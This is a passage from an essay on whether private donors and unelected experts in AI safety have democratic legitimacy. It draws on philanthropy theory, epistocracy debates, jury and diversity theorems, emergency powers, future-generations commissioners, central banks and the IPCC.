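Reich's defence of foundations rests on what he calls discovery. Politicians need results before the next election and companies need profits. A foundation needs neither, so it can back an idea that may fail or take twenty years to work. If the idea works, voters can adopt it through their government, and if it fails, they have lost little more than the tax relief. The lack of accountability that makes foundations look suspicious also lets them take these risks. When the president of the Hewlett Foundation said he felt accountable to public opinion, Reich answered in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that a foundation protecting its reputation would take fewer risks.

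Critics doubt that foundations behave this way. In *Funding Conventional Wisdom*, the education historian Diane Ravitch (2013) agreed that the Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations had once tested new ideas for schools, but thought they had receded into the background about a dozen years earlier. Existential-risk donors have a better record, since almost nobody else was paying for research on dangerous AI when they started. They fit the theory less well now, because a donor who expects dangerous AI within a few years and approves $10 million in 12 days is not running a patient twenty-year experiment.

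A second defence is pluralism, the view that many donors with different ideas can check the state and one another. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives examples in *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). The heiress Katharine McCormick paid for the research behind the first combined contraceptive pill. When President George W. Bush restricted federal money for stem-cell research in 2001, private donors kept the field going. Alexander argues that if one organisation pays for everything, one bad decision can stop a whole line of research.

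This is a good argument against leaving everything to the government, but it counts equally against relying on one dominant donor. According to Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Reich expects decentralisation to come from mass giving and looks to foundations for discovery instead. The philosopher Robert Taylor has argued that competition among philanthropists protects recipients from domination, because they can take their projects to another donor. An AI safety researcher has less of that protection than a museum director in New York, because Coefficient Giving supplies about 70% of the grants and there are only a few other funders.

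Alexander also argues that the worry about donors' power is out of proportion. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism* updates his comparison to 2024, when the US federal budget was almost $7 trillion, more than 400 times the $16 billion that the top 50 donors gave. But most of the federal budget goes to pensions, healthcare, defence and interest, and a donor can dominate a subject on which the government spends little. In Alexander's own example, the government spent about $369 million a year on programmes mainly concerned with climate change, while the Hewlett Foundation's climate pledge alone was $600 million. Although he was comparing a whole pledge with one year of spending, the example still supports his critics as much as it supports him.

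Tuna and Moskovitz paid for bail for poor defendants and for a campaign to change the bail system. Alexander next argues that if the government had taxed that money away, it would have used it to help lock the same people up. This will persuade readers who agree with him about bail, but a billionaire who wanted longer sentences could use the same reasoning, so the argument defends only donors whose goals the reader shares.

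Alexander adds that Americans trust philanthropy more than Congress. That suggests people see philanthropy as legitimate, but it doesn't give donors a right to decide. His stronger argument is that if newspapers attack billionaires for their gifts and ignore their yachts, billionaires may give less and buy more yachts. There is little sign of such a shift in AI safety so far. Coefficient expects to give more than twice as much there in 2026 as in 2025.

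The defence of private donors that best fits existential risk is that the problem has been neglected. Singer notes that Alan Turing warned about intelligent machines in the 1950s, and governments did very little for decades. A donor who funds work that nobody else will fund does not take a decision away from the public, because the public was not making one.

But donors can cite government neglect only while it lasts. Several governments now run AI safety institutes, and Congress has bills on the subject before it. A government can also consider a danger and dismiss it, as Trump did when he called an AI takeover a hoax. Donors who carry on after that are dissenting from an elected president. Democracies protect dissent, but these donors can no longer say that the government has overlooked the problem, so they need the pluralist defence.

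### Four kinds of grant

Reich's defence depends on the public being free to reject what a foundation has tried. That freedom varies with the type of grant.

Private funding is easiest to defend when it pays for basic research. If a donor pays mathematicians to study how AI systems reason, other researchers can check the results and legislators can ignore them. The exception is a discovery with commercial value. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model easier to sell, so companies will probably adopt the technique without asking whether voters approve.

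Paying to train officials is harder to defend as an experiment. It is unclear what result would show that a fellowship programme had failed, and voters cannot reject advice if they do not know who paid for it. The effects also outlast the grant, since a former fellow may spend thirty years in government. An elected official does keep control, because a senator can dismiss a fellow. A programme with several funders and full disclosure could instead be defended on pluralist grounds, since it could claim to add to the range of advice that legislators receive.

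A donor who lobbies already has an answer and wants the legislature to adopt it. In Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*, Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, defends advocacy on other grounds, as a major way for citizens to use their rights of speech and assembly. American law nevertheless forbids foundations to lobby, with narrow exceptions, though it is less strict with the charities they fund. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, donors get no deduction for gifts to political groups or to groups whose purpose is to lobby for changes in the law, so the fourth premise does not apply to those gifts.

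Yet lobbying gives the public its clearest chance to refuse what donors want, whereas voters have no vote on the fellowships donors fund. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite its sponsors' efforts. When Tuna and Moskovitz funded a California ballot measure against cramped cages for farm animals, it needed voters' approval to become law. The donors helped put the question on the ballot, and their money probably affected the result, but anyone who disliked the idea could vote against it.

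Reich's defence is weakest when donors found or invest in AI companies. The Standard reports that Musk helped to create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against the dangers of AI, and that Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic are further examples. An investment in a for-profit company earns no charitable deduction, so the public subsidises it less than it does a research grant, but the public also has far less chance to say no to it.

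In 2016 a government could have closed OpenAI with little effect on anyone outside it. Closing it today would not undo its effects, because rivals have learned its methods and some of its former staff founded Anthropic. OpenAI also carried on after Musk turned against it. Governments can still regulate both companies, but these businesses now have enormous wealth, millions of customers and strong reasons to resist.

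Alexander compares philanthropy to an investment fund, where one huge success can make up for a hundred failures. That works if a failed grant only wastes money. But if a donor helps start a company hoping to make AI safer, and it speeds up a dangerous race instead, everyone bears the loss. People disagree about whether this has happened with OpenAI or Anthropic, and their supporters would say that less careful companies would have built the same technology. Either way, the public never had the chance to refuse the consequences of founding these companies.

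So the public may be unable to reject a donor's decision later for two reasons. People may not know there is anything to reject. This is the danger with officials' training, and disclosure can largely fix it. Or people may know about the decision but be unable to reverse its effects. Disclosure can't solve that second problem, so the donor needs some form of public permission before acting.

### If the donor does nothing

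A donor who accepted all these objections might keep the $1 million, which would put about a third of it under democratic control. In the cash example, the Treasury would have $332,500 more, and Congress would decide how to spend it, almost certainly on something other than AI. The donor would still have the other $667,500, and voters would have no say over how it was used.

If Tuna and Moskovitz stopped funding AI safety, the public would gain little control over the agenda. Companies would employ a larger share of the people who study AI safety and would choose more of the research questions. Legislators would still hear from lobbyists, but a larger share of those lobbyists would have a product to sell. The donors behind Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, would face less opposition. One donor's withdrawal can therefore make political influence less equal, because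 other rich donors remain.

This is a strong reason not to blame an individual for giving, but a weaker defence of the system, because a legislature could limit every large donor at once or pay for independent research itself. Someone can believe both that Moskovitz should keep giving and that no society should depend on him to do so.

Instead of giving on their own terms or not at all, donors can also let other people decide how to spend the money, or give it to the state. The IRS allows a deduction for gifts to federal, state and local governments if they are solely for public purposes. A gift without conditions would give full control to elected officials, who could spend it on roads instead of AI safety. If the donor required them to spend it on AI safety, the money would fund that work, but a private priority would enter a public budget. That could be worse for political equality than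 an ordinary grant, because officials would be using the authority of the state to carry out a donor's wishes.

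## Can expert knowledge or extreme danger justify deciding without public consent?

If a donor is right that AI could soon kill everyone, giving money to the state without conditions can seem reckless, because officials who have barely thought about the danger may spend it on roads. Researchers, company heads and presidents may feel the same way about leaving decisions to the public when they believe they understand a danger that the public does not.

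### Does knowing more give anyone the right to rule?

Plato thought philosophers should be kings because they knew best. Political theorists now call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of the philosopher David Estlund, sets out a common argument for it:

1. Political questions have true and false answers.
2. Only a small elite knows the true answers.
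3. If so, that elite should rule.
4. Therefore, the elite should rule.

For AI, the first two premises are partly right. Whether a given system can escape its developers' control is a question of fact, and people who study such systems for a living are more likely to know the answer. But their technical knowledge doesn't make them experts on which risks are worth taking.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them the right to rule. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors are allowed to operate on us mainly because we consent, and their greater knowledge would not be enough without that consent.

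Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another basis for its authority. He requires a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He excludes the views of crazy or vicious people, such as those who think their race should rule others, but a mistaken view can still qualify. So on his account, even if the pope really knew God's will, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists.

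The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people about just as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that "What makes you boss?" is a real question and sometimes has a good answer. But he argued elsewhere in the exchange that citizens could reasonably doubt whether economists or graduates should have extra power. Those doubts defeat the claim to authority even if they are wrong. AI safety researchers face the same difficulty. A citizen who learns that many of them share funders, web forums and neighbourhoods has reasonable grounds for doubt, even if the researchers are right.

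Estlund still thinks accuracy matters. Deciding laws by coin toss would give all citizens equal influence, since no one could affect the result, but few people would feel bound by those laws. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials do much better than chance at finding the guilty. Similarly, a legislature that wrongly dismisses a danger usually keeps its authority.

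Estlund says this authority has limits but does not say where they lie. A decision that could kill everyone might well fall outside them. That would mean only that the government had no authority over that decision, and a donor or scientist would still need some other claim to it.

### Keeping the incompetent out

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) uses the jury example to argue against democracy. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that believes bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim, and he argues that nobody should have to submit to any of them. From this he draws a "competence principle" that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force as a result of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. Voters choose the people who use that force, so he thinks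 the principle applies to them too. He suggests an exam, like a driving test, that citizens must pass before they can vote.

Brennan denies committing the expert/boss fallacy. He claims only that ignorant and unreasonable people should not be bosses, not that experts should be.

Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe the two standard objections to epistocracy. Citizens will reasonably disagree about who is competent, and the competent group may have biases that outweigh its knowledge. Brennan admits that his voter exam is open to both objections. For example, it might fail a voter for not knowing economics in an election mainly about civil liberties. He concludes that universal and restricted suffrage are both unjust, but that restricted suffrage is less unjust and would probably give better results.

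Brennan later listed other possible forms of epistocracy on the blog Page 99 Test (2016), including panels of experts that could veto laws. Such a panel would be the closest match to AI policy. Suppose ten AI scientists could strike down any law that weakened safety rules. If existing experts chose the ten, experts would be certifying one another. If elected officials chose them and could change their powers, the panel would be an ordinary case of delegation, like a central bank, with its authority coming from the officials.

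In an abstract posted on The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Ilya Somin thinks the biggest problem with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, may be that nobody knows enough to make it work well. *The 'Better Argument' in Legitimate Risk Governance* considers the narrower proposal that experts should make risk decisions because the public misjudges danger. The chapter finds this flawed both in practice and on grounds of legitimacy, and prefers to correct people's mistakes through public deliberation.

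Brennan's reasoning also creates problems for unelected people who hold power. He bases the competence principle partly on the idea that exposing people to undue risk is unjust. An AI company that releases a dangerous model after careless testing exposes people to such risk, even though it uses no force. So does an expert who persuades a government to adopt emergency powers on the basis of a guess.

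### Who can tell which experts are right?

Estlund agrees that moving some issues from voters to the right experts would lead to better decisions. In a passage that Brennan quotes, he says the difficulty is "knowing, and publicly justifying, which experts to rely on for which issues".

People can check a weather forecaster within a month or so. If it rains on about seven in ten of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, she is probably good at her job. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe in the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%, and you trust them equally. If ten years pass safely, you should then favour the second expert by only about 52 to 48, because the first thought that outcome 90% likely and the second thought it 99% likely. If the catastrophe happens, the evidence will favour the first expert, but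 it will come too late to use.

Published estimates vary widely. Cremer and Kemp contrast Toby Ord's figure of one in six for an existential catastrophe over the coming century with Nick Bostrom's of more than one in four. The astronomer Martin Rees gave even odds of collapse or extinction by 2100. The three were not estimating quite the same thing, so it is even harder to say who was closest. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord's estimate for AI relied on a survey of machine learning researchers. They doubt that such a survey can show whether AI is an existential risk, and worry that putting a number on a guess makes it look scientific.

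Outsiders can test parts of a forecast. A researcher who correctly predicts what AI systems will be able to do next year deserves more trust about the year after. That record is weaker evidence that the researcher can predict whether the systems will turn on people, or whether a particular law would stop them. Approval from other experts is even weaker evidence if they all learned the same assumptions.

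### Do diverse groups judge better?

If nobody can reliably pick out the best experts, a mixed group might be a safer choice. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page went further and claimed to have shown that a randomly chosen team could beat a team of the best individuals.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how this can happen. The version here adds names and a story. Three engineers are trying to improve a safety device with four possible designs, and D is the best.

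| Current design | Value | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | Changes it to B | Is stuck | Changes it to B |
| B | 0.50 | Is stuck | Changes it to C | Is stuck |
| C | 0.75 | Changes it to D | Is stuck | Is stuck |
| D | 1.00 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Ann is the best engineer, ending with an average value of 0.75 across the four starting points, while Ben and Cara each average 0.69. But a team of identical Anns does no better than one Ann, because they all get stuck at B. Ben and Cara together average 0.81. Starting from A, Cara gets them to B and Ben gets them to C. Ann and Ben do better still, because together they always reach D.

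Ann and Cara also differ, but Cara can't improve anything that Ann can't, so adding her to Ann's team achieves nothing. Romaniega concludes that a group benefits from someone who can make progress where the others are stuck. *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, from the University of Michigan, where Page worked, explains that by diversity Hong and Page meant different ways of tackling a problem, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age. A committee drawn from ten countries may therefore gain little accuracy if all its members trained on the same course, though it might still be fairer than a committee from one country.

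In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that Hong and Page's theorem was false as stated, because it needed an extra assumption that no two solutions are equally good. She found the repaired theorem trivial. If there are six kinds of problem solver and unlimited copies of each, a team chosen by 50 rolls of a die will almost certainly include all six kinds. The best 50 solvers from 10,000 rolls will probably all be copies of the same one. The random team wins because it contains the best solver and the five other kinds. Real job applicants don't come in identical copies, so the theorem gives an employer no reason to prefer a random team.

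Hong and Page had also run a computer simulation with 6,840 different search rules, in which ten random rules working together beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result, but when she chose the most diverse teams possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random team. She therefore attributed the random teams' success to randomness, which computer scientists already knew could improve a search.

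Other scholars have defended the original claim. The philosopher Daniel Singer argues in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain the result, and that Thompson's objection shows that we need better ways to measure it. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but values her point about randomness. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which repeated and analysed the simulations, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models cannot show when.

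The dispute matters here because the political theorist Hélène Landemore built a defence of democracy on Hong and Page's work. She argues that including more people brings in more ways of thinking, so an inclusive democracy should on average decide better than a wise few. Cremer and Kemp rely on both Landemore's work and Hong and Page's to argue that more democracy would make the study of existential risk more accurate.

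Romaniega's main objection to this political use, which is hard to answer, is that in the model everyone agrees which design is better and nobody ever makes things worse. Voters do not agree like this about AI policy. One person wants a cure for cancer as soon as possible, another wants to keep her job, and each may think the other's improvement makes things worse. Romaniega accepts that diversity is valuable, but thinks a proper use of these theorems would support a version of epistocracy.

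Whom to consult also depends on the kind of question. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports earlier research finding that diversity mattered more when groups estimated a quantity, and ability mattered more in hard technical problems. This suggests asking a broad group how likely a catastrophe is, and specialists whether a particular safeguard has a flaw. How much risk people should accept is a different kind of question, because they could know every relevant fact and still disagree.

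### When a hundred opinions count as one

An older theorem, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, shows when a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. It applies to yes-or-no questions on which people vote independently and each has a better than even chance of being right. Suppose 101 people vote this way and each is right 60% of the time. On average about 61 of them will be right, and a majority needs only 51. The number who are right typically varies by about five from vote to vote, so it will rarely fall below 51, and the majority is right about 98% of the time.

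This works only if people make their mistakes separately. If all 101 copy one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is also right 60% of the time.

| How 101 people reach their opinions | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| By copying one of three independent sources in roughly equal numbers, each source right 60% of the time | 65% |
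| By all copying one source that is right 60% of the time | 60% |
| Independently, each right 40% of the time | 2% |

Experts may lose much of their advantage when they rely on the same evidence. If 101 experts all rely on one study with an 80% chance of being right, their majority vote will be right less often than that of 101 independent amateurs who are each right 60% of the time. AI safety researchers don't copy one another that closely, and they disagree publicly about many things. But the more funders, staff and assumptions they share, the less evidence each extra warning adds.

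The public is no more independent. Millions of people may get their opinion of AI from a handful of news stories or from their party's leader. Voters can also be wrong more often than chance, and the last row of the table shows that adding more such voters makes a majority less likely to be right. Estlund gives racial prejudice as an example of an error that could make people less accurate than a coin toss.

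Estlund doubts that Condorcet's jury theorem can justify democracy, because many political choices have more than two options and nobody can simply assume that voters do better than chance. The theorem also gives majority rule less support than he suggests. He says that 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time are almost certain to produce a correct majority, but the chance is only about 73%. It takes roughly 10,000 such people to reach 98%.

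A government can't use Condorcet's theorem to decide whether to trust experts or voters about extinction, because nobody knows how often either group is right. The theorem does give a reason to fund independent research and to let the public hear from people who disagree.

### When waiting could be fatal

People who want to act without consent may also argue that there is no time to ask for it. Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is the best-known argument of this kind. It compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what is inside. Most of the balls drawn so far have been good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it.

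The economist Robin Hanson quotes Bostrom's example of "easy nukes" in his response to Bostrom, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. In this hypothetical, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might ban physics research, or try to get rid of all glass or metal. If they failed, people would keep setting off bombs until nobody could find the materials to make another.

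Even if only one person in a million would use such a bomb, that would be 8,000 people worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He calls today's world "semi-anarchic" because states cannot watch everyone, no world authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives differ widely. He also considers dangers other than easy nukes. A country might find a way to destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation, an experiment might go disastrously wrong, or millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe.

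Bostrom's remedy combines the constant surveillance that Cremer and Kemp criticise with far more effective global governance and with policing that stops people before they act. He writes that in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the dangerous technology. Consent would then be especially hard to get, because citizens would have to give up their privacy over a technology that did not yet exist, relying on experts whose forecasts they could not check.

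In his 2002 paper, Bostrom also argued that countries might sometimes have to violate another country's sovereignty to stop it developing a technology that could cause extinction. Cremer and Kemp find it dangerous to base such recommendations on speculative thought experiments. Bostrom's defenders can reply that he was describing what survival might require under certain conditions, which is a legitimate subject for a philosopher. But even if the hypothesis is true, that does not establish who may run the surveillance or order the attack, so Estlund's question also applies to whoever does.

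### What emergency powers have done

Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would abuse emergency measures because of what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which officials respond to a crisis by strengthening their own power and hiding how they use it. The more people fear a threat, the easier it is to justify emergency powers, so they are easiest to justify when the threat is extinction.

Cremer and Kemp's main example is nuclear weapons. Because of the threat of sudden war, the United States let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and "in twenty-five minutes seventy million people will be dead". The same threat also justified extreme secrecy in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Cremer and Kemp say this secrecy weakened democratic control, and they doubt that it did much to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

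Cremer and Kemp's second example is the Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. They also blame it for later mass surveillance, including the PRISM programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, though PRISM rested mainly on laws that Congress passed in 2007 and 2008. Elected legislators formally authorised these powers, and the Senate passed the Patriot Act 98–1, but a vote taken in a panic gives little assurance that anyone has thought about the policy.

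Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This is suggestive, but badly prepared governments may also use more emergency powers, and poor preparation could cause the deaths. Their historical cases better support the claim that temporary powers can become permanent.

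Delaying action to seek public consent can also be deadly. There is no time for a referendum during a missile attack, and there might be only hours to respond to an AI system that was copying itself onto computers around the world. Delay also adds risk when the danger is slower. If AI had a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, and a law would remove that risk completely, six months of public consultation before passing it would add about one percentage point to the risk of extinction.

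Acting without public consent also carries risk. Ord and Bostrom both count a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the delay from consulting the public would raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Someone who thinks tyranny is as bad as extinction should still wait if skipping the consultation would raise the chance of tyranny by more than that. Nobody knows either number, but a calculation that includes only the risk from delay omits a danger that AI safety researchers themselves recognise.

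Governments can avoid much of this dilemma by asking for consent in advance. For instance, a legislature could let a regulator halt a dangerous AI system for 14 days, require a court to approve any extension, and make the power lapse after two years unless legislators renew it. The regulator could then act within hours under rules that the public's representatives had debated calmly. Such a law would not help with a danger nobody foresaw, and a frightened legislature might renew the power every time.

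People who argue from urgency also assume that the public would refuse or take too long to decide. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to be cautious about risks that could kill them. They note that people have shown little support for using nuclear weapons, and that critics often accuse the public of being too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Similarly, most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. An official who wants to slow AI down may therefore have less reason to bypass voters than one who wants to speed it up.

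### Who speaks for people not yet born?

Future people have more to lose from extinction than anyone, and they cannot vote. Longtermists conclude that somebody must speak for them. That conclusion does not show that donors should be the ones to do it, or that whoever speaks for future people may also make decisions for them.

Anyone can claim to represent future people, because they cannot object. A donor who wants to slow AI down can say that future people would want to exist, and the founder of an AI company can say that they would not want to wait for medicines that AI might discover. Philosophers also disagree about whether people are wronged if they are never brought into existence, so it is disputed whether people who may never exist should be represented.

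When a young child needs someone to speak for her in a lawsuit, a judge can appoint a guardian, reject one with a conflicting interest, and replace one who does the job badly. No one has the power to appoint or replace the donors who speak for future generations. Some of these donors have also held shares in AI companies, a conflict of interest that would concern a judge choosing a guardian.

The patience that Reich values in foundations makes donors useful advocates for future people, but it does not give them the authority to decide for those people, just as advocating for children does not give a charity custody of them.

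Several countries have tried appointing a public official to represent future generations. In 2001 Israel's parliament created the post of commissioner for future generations, who could examine bills and ask public bodies for information. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another. Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, mainly to protect the environment, but since 2012 that official has been a deputy to the country's general ombudsman.

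Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 law. The commissioner can review how public bodies take the long term into account. Those bodies must normally follow the commissioner's recommendations, and publish their reasons if they don't. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, though cost and environmental damage were already strong arguments against it.

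These officials have a better claim to speak for the future than any donor, because elected bodies created their posts and defined their powers. That also makes them weak, since a government that finds a commissioner inconvenient can merge the office into another or leave it empty. Letting the commissioner veto laws would solve that but bring back Estlund's problem, because living citizens would have to obey someone because of what unborn people supposedly want. A power to delay a decision and demand a public answer is easier to justify. An AI commissioner with that power could make a minister explain in writing why the government had ignored a warning.

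### When the reasons are dangerous

Consent normally depends on knowing the reasons for a policy, but sometimes publishing those reasons would spread the danger. Bostrom calls this an information hazard. In the world of easy nukes, a government that explained why it was confiscating batteries would be telling people how to build a bomb. More realistically, the same problem would arise if a government banned the sale of certain laboratory materials because an AI system had found a way to turn them into a deadly virus.

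Officials can often describe a danger without explaining how to create it. Citizens have argued about nuclear weapons since 1945 without knowing how to build one. They need to know roughly how many people a weapon could kill, who controls it and what a policy would cost. A government can publish all of that safely.

A dispute over bird flu research shows how this can work. By 2011, two teams of scientists had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. Other scientists objected, and in 2012, after reading revised versions of the papers, the board supported publication. Both papers appeared that year. People disagreed about whether this was wise, but the public knew that information was being withheld, who was judging whether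 it should be published, and roughly what it concerned.

When even an outline of dangerous information is unsafe to publish, people with a public mandate can examine it in private, as judges and legislators already do with military secrets. They should be able to call experts who disagree with the government, and the law should set a date for releasing whatever is no longer dangerous. Otherwise, officials will be tempted to hide their mistakes along with the dangerous details.

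Private oversight has a serious weakness because legislators may be barred from telling the public what they learn. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how their government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining why. Two years later Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the Act to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress ended the practice in 2015. Legislators who see secret evidence therefore need a way to publish it, such as a committee vote, when the government is hiding it only because voters would object.

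The same rules should apply to AI companies and research groups, which may find dangerous information before any government does. A company that discovers its model can design a virus has good reason to keep the method secret, but no good reason to decide alone whether the model is safe to sell. It can show the evidence to a public authority and tell everyone else that the problem exists.

Very little of the secrecy around AI policy protects people from weapons. Hiding a donor's name does not, and neither does circulating a bill in confidence.

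## How do public expert bodies get their mandate?

A public authority that could halt a dangerous AI system would itself depend on unelected experts. Such experts already hold power in other fields. In Britain, nine of them set the interest rate that helps determine what millions of households pay on their mortgages. Their authority comes from Parliament, which gave the Bank of England the job in 1998 and could take it back.

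### Central banks

The British government sets an inflation target, currently 2% a year, and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee chooses the interest rate. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, appoints four of the nine members directly. The committee publishes its minutes and each member's vote, and members answer questions from MPs. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter to the Chancellor. The governor wrote several of these letters during the period of high inflation that included a rate of 11.1% in October 2022.

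The committee easily passes the first three of the five tests, because elected politicians authorised it, can abolish it and can read its reasons. It does less well on the other two, because a homeowner can't appeal against a rate rise, and a rate cut a few months later doesn't bring back a business that closed in the meantime.

Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank of England until 2013, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that unelected officials hold too much government power and that the usual defence of central banks no longer covers everything they do. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020), he complains that most people defend these banks' independence entirely in economic terms, which he thinks is far from enough in a democracy.

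The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* argues that expertise isn't enough to justify delegating decisions, because experts could publish advice and let politicians decide. The better reason to delegate is that politicians find some promises hard to keep. A government that wants stable prices may still push for low interest rates before an election and leave voters to face the inflation afterwards. Officials who don't need votes, and whose reputations depend on meeting the target, are more likely to stick to it.

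On this reasoning, AI researchers' knowledge qualifies them to advise. Legislators would have a reason to go further and delegate decisions if they wanted strict safety tests but expected to waive them whenever a large company threatened to move abroad.

Tucker would delegate power to an independent agency only under strict conditions. The main ones are:

1. Legislators set a clear goal, and outsiders can check whether the agency is meeting it.
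2. The agency does not make large choices between values or between social groups.
3. The law limits the tools it may use.
4. It publishes its reasoning, including the principles it will follow where the law leaves it discretion.
5. Legislators question it regularly. According to The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of the book, they should also object publicly and explicitly if they decide it is failing.
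6. The law settles in advance what happens in an emergency, so that the agency does not extend its own powers.

The second condition is the hardest to meet, as the European Central Bank found. In 2015 it began buying government bonds to raise inflation towards its target, and by late 2019 it held more than €2 trillion of them under one programme. Critics in Germany argued that it had moved from monetary policy into economic policy, which belongs to elected governments. In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court largely agreed, ruling that the bank had exceeded its powers because it had not shown that it had weighed the effects on savers, tenants, homeowners and shareholders.

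The European Union's top court had upheld the programme in 2018, and many lawyers thought the German judges had no authority to overrule it. Every interest rate decision moves money between savers and borrowers, so no central bank can avoid affecting social groups. The German court asked only for evidence that the European Central Bank had considered those effects. The bank released documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases went on. Changing the bank's mandate would be much harder than changing the Bank of England's, because every EU country would have to agree to amend a treaty.

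### Climate science with governments in the room

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has much less power than a central bank, because it only gives advice. Two UN bodies set it up in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. It assesses published research and avoids recommending particular policies.

Governments, which have one vote each, first elect the panel's leaders. In July 2023 they chose the British scientist Jim Skea as chair, by 90 votes to 69 in a run-off against the Brazilian scientist Thelma Krug. They also elected the rest of the 34-member bureau, which serves until the panel finishes its next set of reports, usually five to seven years.

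Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the bureau chooses among them, seeking a mix of expertise, regions and sexes. For the reports of 2021 and 2022, it picked 721 people from 2,858 nominees. The authors write drafts, and outside experts and governments comment on them. The 2021 report on the physical science drew more than 78,000 comments. Authors must respond to each one, and the IPCC publishes the responses.

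Finally, government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. A sentence normally stays only if no government objects. Delegates can ask for different wording or push to delete a sentence, but the authors can refuse any change that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without going through them line by line.

The advantage is that governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved. The 2021 summary called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet, and all the governments' delegates, including those from oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia, had approved that sentence. A foundation or university could have published the same sentence, but no government would have been committed to it.

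Governments can use the approval process to remove text that embarrasses them. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead a chapter of the 2014 report, complained that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation because each passage made some government uncomfortable. The material stayed in the full chapter, which far fewer officials read. Approval also takes time, and a panel on AI that reported every six years would describe systems no longer in use.

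The IPCC's process also misses some mistakes. Its 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The IPCC admitted the error in 2010, and after an outside review it adopted a formal policy on conflicts of interest.

### Two panels on AI

Two international bodies on AI now resemble the IPCC, but governments have less control over their reports than over the IPCC's. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it and provides the staff. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, named representatives to advise him. These representatives could comment on drafts, but Bengio and the independent writers had the final say. The first full report appeared in January 2025 and the second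 in February 2026. The United States backed the first but declined to back the second.

Bengio kept his ties to private donors after his public appointment. LawZero, the non-profit research group he launched in 2025, took money from Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving. Ministers should not treat the report's warnings as fully independent of warnings from other groups funded by the same donors, though the funding is no reason to think the report is wrong.

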